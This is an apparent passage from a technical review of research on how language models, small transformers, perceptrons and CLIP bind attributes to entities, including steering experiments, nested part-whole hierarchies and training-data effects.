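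In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, a few directions out of 4,096 predicted the indices almost perfectly. Accuracy levelled off at two to five directions and was highest in the middle layers, roughly 10 to 20. Plotted along the first two directions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with entities in order along one axis and relations along the other.

In an idealised grid, the activation at an attribute is its content plus *e***u** + *r***v**, where *e* is the entity index, *r* is the relation index, and **u** and **v** are fixed directions. Two directions are enough for any number of cells, but the cells become crowded on the plane as their number grows. A tensor product of three entity roles and four relation roles would need twelve directions, but it could keep every cell independent of the others.

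Word order alone could produce a similar pattern, because entities and relations with higher indices tend to appear later in the text. To test this, the researchers shuffled the attributes of the second and third entities. They kept the first entity's attributes in place to define the order of the relations. Directions learned from the shuffled texts still explained about 80% of the variation in the original indices, and the reverse was also true. Prediction remained accurate when the text gave one fact about each entity before returning to the first.

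In another test, the researchers left out some of the relations, in 13 different patterns. The directions still explained about 95% of the variation. So if the text never mentioned the red car's doors, its engine would still be at (1, 3), and the cell for the doors would be empty. They did not test whether a model can detect an empty cell, which it would have to do to report a missing part.

They also replaced the indices 1, 2, 3, 4 with unevenly spaced numbers such as 1, 3, 9, 27, and could still predict them well. They conclude that the activations encode order and not exact numbers. This is weak evidence, because four evenly spaced points on a line would explain 84% of the variation in 1, 3, 9, 27.

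Two independent coordinates may also be too simple a picture. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) varied two properties in a binding task and measured how far their effects on the activations departed from simple addition. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, this interaction accounted for 9% to 22% of the combined effect in early layers and 49% to 82% in middle layers. The experiment did not use entity and relation indices, but it suggests that middle-layer activations also encode particular combinations, which a grid of independent coordinates would not capture.

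### Moving attributes and questions across the grid

To find out whether the models use the grid, the researchers asked questions that show the relation by example. One text says where Sean and Jose were born, and that Sean lives in Perm and Jose lives in Berlin. The question is "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" If the question asked directly where Jose is living, the model could search for similar wording. Here it has to infer the relation from "Perm" and apply it to Jose.

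In the first test, the researchers shifted the activation at an attribute such as "Berlin" towards 10,000 points spread over the plane. At each point they recorded the score of "Berlin" as the answer to its own question. They did the same for the other attributes and mapped which attribute scored highest at each point. The map divided into cells, one for each pair of indices, with a different attribute scoring highest in each cell. A few cells were missing in some sets of texts, apparently because they overlap in two dimensions.

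This map is weaker evidence than it looks. The edit changes nothing when the target point is the attribute's own position, and it grows with distance from there. If larger edits simply did more damage, each point would still go to the nearest attribute, and the map would look much the same. The test shows that these directions matter, but not that moving gold to (1, 1) gives it the role of the red car's wheels.

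Steering one index at a time is a better test because each change should produce a specific new answer. For the cars, the question might be "The red car is to steel as the blue car is to what?", and the correct answer is gold, the material of the blue car's wheels. Raising the relation index of "steel" in the question from 1 to 2 should change the answer to brass, the material of the blue car's doors. Changing the entity index of "the blue car" instead should change the answer to the material of a different car's wheels.

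In both models and all five sets of texts, such edits lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the predicted one. Steering either index at the last token of the question had the same effect. The researchers infer that the model takes the relation index from the example and the entity index from the name, combines them at the last token, and retrieves the attribute in the matching cell. They chose the strength of the edits by searching over a range, and report changes in scores, not how often the model's answer changed.

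The researchers disturbed the activations within the grid's directions and, as a control, by a similar amount in random directions. Disturbing the grid sharply reduced accuracy, while the random disturbance had little or no effect. But a few random directions out of 4,096 are unlikely to contain much that the model uses, so almost any useful set of directions would pass this test. The researchers also identified a small number of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, that carry index information to the end of the question. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy far more than disabling random ones.

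Experiments on tables suggest that the two indices can fail separately. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, asked three models to find a row by its value in one column and return its value in another. Wrong answers tended to come from the correct row but the wrong column when the table was written row by row, and from the correct column but the wrong row when it was written column by column.

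For tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, listing by row was 42 to 54 percentage points more accurate than listing by column, and for tables with 4 rows and 64 columns, listing by column was 35 to 59 points more accurate. A long list of cars should therefore be easier to use if it describes one car at a time, and a list of a few cars with dozens of parts each should be easier to use if it goes part by part. Ma and colleagues did not examine activations, but *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) reports that across 16 models the middle layers locate the relevant cell, which is consistent with the grid being clearest at that depth.

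### Order and meaning

The relation index might reflect only the order of the relations, or also their meaning. To test this, Dai and colleagues wrote texts in which some of the four relations had similar meanings. In one version, a person works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. In other versions, the first three or the last three relations had similar meanings.

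The attributes' positions in the grid followed these groups. Jobs the person held were close together, as were jobs the person disliked, and the division moved when the grouping changed. Order alone would not explain this, since the relations always came first, second, third and fourth. Sentence structure might explain part of it, because words such as "but" and "yet" often separated the groups in the examples.

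If meaning affects the grid, parts with similar relations to a car could end up in neighbouring cells. A model might then confuse the wheels' material with the hubcaps' more often than with the engine's. The experiment did not test whether closeness in the grid leads to such errors.

### Transfer between contexts

Directions learned from one set of texts did not always work on another. For instance, directions learned from texts about countries might predict the indices poorly in texts about jobs. The researchers corrected for this by adding a translation vector, the average difference between activations in the two sets. This improved prediction, and they conclude that the grids have the same structure but occupy different positions in activation space.

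That conclusion depends on how they calculated the correction. They averaged separately for each cell, so the vector for (2, 1) could differ from the vector for (1, 3). Adding these vectors moves each cell's average onto the matching average in the other set, whatever the original arrangement was. Choosing the right vector also requires knowing an attribute's cell in advance. The researchers acknowledge that the vectors may contain information about the indices, and in some cases the vectors alone predicted the indices better than the uncorrected activations did. Using a single vector for all twelve cells would have been a stricter test of whether the grids share a structure.

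The method has had some success outside the original texts. On the passages about occupation and gender that Feng and colleagues used for their propositional probes, it identified the right person 94% of the time when the facts contradicted stereotypes, compared with about 83% for the probes and about 56% for asking the model. The task resembles asking which car has the gold wheels, because the method starts from an attribute and finds the entity it belongs to. On a collection of real documents, its predictions were best for those most similar to the training documents.

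### Four wheels in one cell

No attribute appeared twice in these texts, and each cell held only one attribute. But all four steel wheels of the red car would belong at (1, 1). The cell would still contain steel if one wheel were missing, so the model would also have to store the number of wheels there or use a third index for the position of each wheel.

A wheel can also have attributes of its own. In "the blue car has gold wheels, and the wheels have black rims", the wheels are first an attribute of the car and then an entity with a relation to the rims. Dai and colleagues say they did not investigate this change of role. The model may give "wheels" both kinds of label in separate directions, much as Bogdan and Lindsey found for the traits of neighbouring people.

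If a bolt is loose on the blue car's front left wheel, a cell for "bolts of the blue car" would not identify the wheel. Treating every wheel as an entity would give each set of bolts its own cell, but the model would then have to distinguish ten entities (two cars and eight wheels) and follow the chain from car to wheel to bolt.

### Parts within parts

There seems to be no published experiment on how a pretrained language model's activations represent nested possession of this kind. Related work on the part-whole relation mostly concerns general knowledge, such as what parts cars usually have, which would not help a model determine which of two cars has the loose bolt. Proietti and Lenci (2025, *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*) tested whether models know that a wheel is part of a car and not the reverse, and found that they grasp the relation only partially. They left out parts of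 parts because linguists disagree about when a part of a part counts as part of the whole. For example, a branch is part of a tree and a tree is part of a forest, but it sounds odd to call a branch part of a forest.

The closest evidence about particular objects comes from models' outputs. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Values, Wrong Places*, gave models 48 shuffled records and asked them to arrange these in a hierarchy in JSON. In one version, packages belonged to shipments, shipments to orders, and orders to customers. The same labels recurred under different parents, much as every car has a front left wheel. Gemma 4 12B reproduced 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place.

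Gemma often closed a level of the hierarchy too early, which left later records outside the structure. Most of its errors were not failures to match parts with wholes. Qwen3.5-9B's errors were closer to the binding problem. It put 83.5% of the values in the right place, and the records it misplaced went to valid positions under the wrong parent. Across the models, misplaced records usually stayed intact and landed in a position that differed from the correct one by a single label. In the car example, this would be like describing a bolt correctly but putting it on the front left wheel of the wrong car.

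Repeated labels caused many of these errors. When Zhang and colleagues made every label unique, the number of records that Qwen3.5-9B put under the wrong parent fell from 111 to 8. Sorting the input in hierarchical order, without changing the labels, raised the number of perfect answers from 0 of 24 to all 24.

They found similar problems with real protein data, in which atoms are parts of residues and residues are parts of chains. Three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters perfectly arranged 7 to 22 of 48 sets of atoms. After sorting, they arranged 45 to 48 perfectly. However, each record already listed every level it belonged to, like a label on a bolt that names both its wheel and its car, so the models did not have to follow links from one level to the next.

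Evidence on whether deeper nesting lowers accuracy is mixed. The larger Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B got all 24 questions right with two levels. With five levels, they each got 12 of 24 right on one set of hierarchies, but 20 and 23 on another. *Structure-BiEval* (2026) reports that scores fell sharply beyond three levels of nesting, with Llama-3.1-70B dropping from 0.93 on simple data to 0.69 on nested data. *LongFuncEval* (2025) found no clear trend with depth when models answered questions about nested data, but its data and questions also varied across levels.

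*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does test whether a model can follow a chain. Its texts use invented names to state, for example, that a city is in a certain state and that the state is in a certain country. The model then has to name the city's country. Llama2-7B, a 2023 model, could do this when the text contained only one chain. Adding a second, unrelated chain halved the probability it gave to the right answer, so it was close to guessing between the two countries. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B did similarly with one extra chain.

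A text that places one bolt on a wheel of the red car and another on a wheel of the blue car has the same form, and these models might well have guessed which car a given bolt belonged to. But after Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on only 1,000 examples with two chains each, it gave a high probability to the right answer even with five chains. All the names in their texts were different, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could also follow a chain through one of two wheels with the same name.

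## What makes a network learn to bind: models trained from scratch

Llama2-7B went from guessing to following chains of facts after 1,000 suitable training examples, with no change to its architecture. By contrast, researchers who build slots and capsules assume that a network needs purpose-built components to keep objects apart. Studying large pretrained models cannot settle whether it does, because nobody can vary their training data one property at a time. Li and colleagues also leave open how different pretraining objectives lead to binding in vision transformers. Other researchers have therefore trained small networks from scratch and changed one factor at a time.

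### The swap test

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small on sequences of arbitrary words. In "kite lamp kite rose fork", the first three words follow the pattern ABA, so the next word should be "rose". In "kite lamp lamp rose fork", the pattern is ABB, so the next word should be "fork".

A network could get these right by recognising the pattern or by relying on how particular words tend to be used. To tell which, Li and Webb averaged the activations at the third word separately for many ABA and many ABB sequences, then added the difference between the averages to a new sequence. If the network represents the word's role separately from the word itself, this should switch its answer to the other pattern. The flip rate is the share of sequences in which the answer switches.

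| What varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Vocabulary | 0% with 50 words, 5% with 100 | close to 100% from 500 |
| Patterns, with 100 words | 5% with two | 95% with ten |
| Words that always keep one role | near 0% if all do | 98% if none do |

The networks with 200 examples also failed on new sequences, so their low flip rate only confirms that they had learned little. The result for patterns is ambiguous too, because the ten patterns were five words long instead of three. The last row, where half the words always played A and the other half always played B, is more informative. The networks answered new sequences of the same kind almost perfectly, but those with a vocabulary of 100 failed when Li and Webb reversed the words' roles. Networks with larger vocabularies handled the reversal, presumably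 because comparing words is easier than memorising a role for thousands of them.

A large vocabulary isn't essential, though. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained transformers on algebra problems written with only 16 symbols, and reassigned the symbols' meanings in every sequence so that memorising facts about a symbol was useless. The networks learned general strategies, such as using the answer to *ab* for *ba*, instead of the geometric codes for numbers that networks tend to develop when they learn arithmetic with fixed meanings. They also solved problems from unfamiliar algebraic groups almost perfectly.

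Li and Webb measured most flip rates when a network first reached 95% accuracy. With 50 or 100 words, the rate rose sharply if training continued long after that. Network size also affected the rate. With 50 words, the standard network of 86 million parameters had a flip rate of 0% when its accuracy levelled off, while one with half a million parameters had 96%. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut. Limited data may delay the general solution rather than prevent it, and the length of the delay depends partly on the network's size.

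### Pairs of entities and attributes

Li and Webb then studied binding itself, using sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". The words were arbitrary, and their pairings were chosen afresh for each sequence. The equivalent for the two cars would be "red steel blue gold blue", with the answer "gold".

To test for identifiers like those in pretrained language models, they made the same kind of edit at the final word, the query. This edit used the averages for queries about the first pair and for queries about the second. The result counted as a flip if the network gave the other entity's attribute. They estimated the averages from half of the entities and tested the edit on the rest, so the edit could not depend on particular words.

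The experiments on this task varied only two kinds of diversity, vocabulary size and whether each word kept one role. The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five words and at or near 100% with every larger vocabulary tested. Five words allow at most 800 different sequences, few enough for a network to memorise. The flip rate was 100% when any word could be an entity or an attribute, and 44% when every word had only ever been one or the other.

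The second test reversed the roles that words had in training, so it mainly measures whether binding extends to words in an unfamiliar role. Its result should not be generalized to ordinary text, where "Alice" is almost always an entity and "tall" almost always an attribute, and where language models develop identifiers anyway. Parts, however, often change roles. A wheel belongs to a car and has bolts of its own, so a network trained on wheels only as belongings might struggle to bind bolts to them. This is an inference, since the task had no parts.

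Li and Webb also looked for the attention heads responsible. The answer to both "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" and "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice" is "friendly", but Alice is in the first pair of the first sequence and the second pair of the second. Copying the output of two first-layer heads from the first sequence into the second pushed the network towards "tall", the attribute in the second sequence's first pair. These heads evidently carried the pair's position in the sequence rather than the name. Heads in later layers, mainly layers 3 to 5, then helped retrieve the attribute.

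However, the attributes were always the second and fourth words, so editing the query might have swapped two identifiers, or it might only have made the model copy the fourth word instead of the second. Feng and Steinhardt had edited both the names and the attributes in a pretrained model and found that the two edits cancelled out. Li and Webb edited only the query, so their evidence that the attributes carry matching labels is weaker.

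### Binding without attention

Each layer of a multilayer perceptron computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes them through a nonlinear function, without using attention. Li and Webb's perceptron still reached a flip rate of 100% on the binding task, the same as the transformer. It also reached 100% on the pattern task, but it needed about 40,000 training steps to master that task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. Three altered transformers, including one that used the same vectors as queries, keys and values, had flip rates of about 90% to 100%.

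This is compatible with the argument that a single sum of features and identifiers loses the pairing, because the perceptron never adds the words together at the input. It does hold the whole sequence in one vector, but each of the 16 positions has its own 64 entries, laid end to end to make 1,024 numbers. In a simplified example, one number could represent each word: 10 for red, 20 for blue, 1 for steel and 3 for gold. The original scene is then the list (10, 1, 20, 3), and the scene with the wheels exchanged is (10, 3, 20, 1). The lists differ, although both add up to 34.

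The first layer multiplies the input at each position by that position's own weight matrix, then adds the results. This is matrix binding, so the sum can still preserve which input was at which position.

The network must also match the query with the right entity. If *q* is the query and *x*₁ to *x*₄ are the four numbers in the list, two more steps are enough:

1. Measure the mismatch with each car: *d*₁ = |*q* − *x*₁| and *d*₂ = |*q* − *x*₃|.
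2. Compute max(0, *x*₂ − 100*d*₁) + max(0, *x*₄ − 100*d*₂).

For a question about the blue car, *q* = 20, so *d*₁ = 10 and *d*₂ = 0. The first term is zero and the second is 3, which means gold. After the exchange, the same calculation gives 1, which means steel. A perceptron can carry out both steps with units that cut off negative values. Li and Webb do not know how their perceptron solves the task.

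So binding does not require attention, but the input format supplied much of the structure by keeping the words apart and putting every attribute directly after its entity. A photograph of two cars does not come with its parts separated and ordered in this way. Separate weights for each position can also make long inputs difficult. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, found that perceptrons could infer a linear relationship from examples in the input about as well as transformers, but the perceptrons failed completely with more than 26 examples. Longer inputs did little harm to their performance on a classification task. Both kinds of network switched from memorising to using the examples as the data became more diverse, and the transformers needed somewhat less diversity to do so.

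### Symbols the network has never seen

Tong and Pehlevan's perceptron learned a task that an earlier theorem had appeared to make impossible. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) proves that trained perceptrons fail to generalise to symbols absent from their training data. In the proof, each symbol has its own input entry, which is 1 when the symbol is present and 0 otherwise. Training never uses the entries for unseen symbols, so on average the trained network treats those symbols alike. Tong and Pehlevan argue that networks normally turn each symbol into a vector of many numbers first, and that the proof then no longer holds.

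Transformers have trouble with unseen symbols too, and here diverse data is not enough. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, trained transformers on logic problems and held back 100 symbols. During training, the output vectors for these symbols drifted together until the network could hardly tell them apart. For a simple training method, they prove that each step multiplies the distance between two such vectors by at most

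1 − η(λ − *r*²*p*)

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, *r* is the maximum length of the network's final activation vector, and *p* is the highest probability the network gives either symbol. Once the network has learned that these symbols never occur, *p* is close to zero and the distance keeps shrinking.

To reason reliably with new symbols, the models needed diverse data, a special attention head for copying, and symbol vectors that the researchers either froze or periodically reset. This qualifies the conclusion that data matters rather than architecture. Lazić and colleagues found a similar collapse among 99 reserved tokens in Google's Gemma 3 models. This collapse should matter less for ordinary descriptions of cars, which rarely contain tokens absent from a language model's training data.

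### Learning to follow a chain

Binding a bolt to its car takes more than one link. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied how a 12-layer transformer learns to follow several. It read programs of 16 assignments and a query. If a program contains the lines *b* = 8, *q* = *b* and *z* = *q*, the value of *z* is 8. Chains had up to four steps, and the other lines formed distracting chains. The network learned in three stages:

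| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network had learned |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 800 | about 12% | The answer is a digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | up to 56% | The answer is often on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, finally over 99.9% | Follow the chain |

Wu and colleagues traced the final method by changing the digit at the start of a chain and copying the resulting activations, one place at a time, into a run on the original program. In most programs, the digit moved along the chain between layers 6 and 9, from the right-hand side of one assignment to that of the next. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses an operation instead of learning each step separately. The path was harder to trace in the longest chains.

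Digits and variable names occupied different directions in the activations. Swapping only the 10 directions for digits changed the answer as predicted in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the 26 directions for names changed it as predicted in 87.08%.

The network still used its early shortcut alongside this method. If the answer was on the first line, the network often sent it straight to the end of the program without following the chain. This worked in training but failed when programs became much shorter or longer. When the answer was further down, accuracy stayed high even for chains of 13 steps. If those programs still had 16 assignments, this result is less impressive, because a chain of 13 leaves only three other lines that could supply a wrong digit.

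A linear probe could not read the values of all the variables from any one activation vector. At the best layer, it read 31% of the assigned values correctly. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network tracks only the assignments it needs. But attention in this network runs only backwards, so when the network processes an assignment, it has no information about which variable the query will name. It probably works out many chains in advance and stores each result at its own line, where a probe that looks for all the values in one vector would miss it.

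Nested parts form a similar chain. If *r* = 1 stands for the red car, *w* = *r* for one of its wheels and *k* = *w* for a bolt on that wheel, following the chain from *k* leads to the red car. This suggests that a transformer could learn to trace a bolt through its wheel to its car. Finding the car with a missing wheel is a different task, because it requires collecting every wheel whose chain ends at the same car, and the network never had to gather variables in this way. An equals sign also passes on only a single value, whereas a wheel has its own material and position, which the network must not confuse with the car's.

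### Data that makes binding unnecessary

Wu and colleagues had to design the programs carefully because, in early experiments with fewer distracting chains, networks could answer correctly from surface clues, such as which chain was longest. Captions on the web may also let CLIP rely on surface clues. Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, trained small CLIP models on images of altered handwritten digits, with captions listing attributes such as colour, size and thickness. They then tested whether the models preferred a correct caption to one with an attribute swapped between two digits. The table gives the range of scores across six attributes. Guessing would score 50%.

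| Captions in training | Small model, small batches | Larger model, larger batches |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 50–54% | 50–74% |
| Ideal | 62–95% | 98–100% |

The realistic captions were based on a sample of 100 web images. They often left out an object or most of its attributes, and favoured whichever object stood out. Matching the concepts was therefore usually enough to pair images with captions, as Koishigarina and colleagues had suggested for CLIP's own training. In the ideal data, every image and caption had two objects, neither object stood out, and captions gave about 3.5 attributes per object. Adding swapped captions to the realistic data raised accuracy on colour from 50% to 77%. The same small model reached 95% with ideal data.

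Binding became worse above 3.5 attributes per object, probably because a long list of attributes identifies an image even if the model ignores how they are paired. A caption that lists every feature of two cars could therefore teach less about binding than a shorter one. The training data has to include cases that differ only in how attributes are paired, which is a more specific requirement than diversity.

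Generalising to new pairings also depends on how the network combines features. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) found that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object. This sum accounted for 75% to 92% of the variation. But CLIP had no simple rule for building an object's vector from its features, which probably prevents its image and text encoders from agreeing on unfamiliar combinations. Transformers trained from scratch on enough combinations learned such a rule, which involved multiplying features, as tensor products do.

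### From small networks to large ones

These tasks isolate causes that are hard to find in a large model, but small networks may solve them differently from large ones. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) identified three steps in Llama3-70B: some attention heads turn words into abstract roles, others continue the pattern of roles, and a third group converts the predicted role back into a word. Li and Webb's transformers developed only the first kind of head. These networks applied the pattern by rotating their activations so that the right word ended up in the directions that determine the output. Li and Webb suspect that training on a greater variety of rules would produce the other two kinds of head, but they have not tested this.

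One result from a small network has a counterpart in large ones. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on lists of up to eight coloured shapes, each with its own label, and asked for the label of the shape with a given colour. With text alone, the network learned to match items by their position in the list and got only 37.2% right on longer lists. After further training that included images of the shapes, it got 69.5% right on the same text task. It now matched colours and shapes by their content, presumably because objects in an image have no fixed order to exploit. Spacing out the text with tokens that the network had to ignore raised accuracy less, to 57.5%.

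Buzeta and colleagues then compared three generations of Qwen language models with the versions that accept images. In each generation, the version that accepts images relied more on the queried word, relative to its position, than the text-only version did. The ratio of the word signal to the position signal rose from 1.82 to 2.46 in Qwen3, but only from 1.38 to 1.50 in Qwen2 and from 1.22 to 1.28 in Qwen2.5. The small network shifted in the same direction, although the released models may differ in more than their exposure to images. The text-only Qwen models already used both signals, so the change was one of degree, whereas the small network had begun by relying almost entirely on position.
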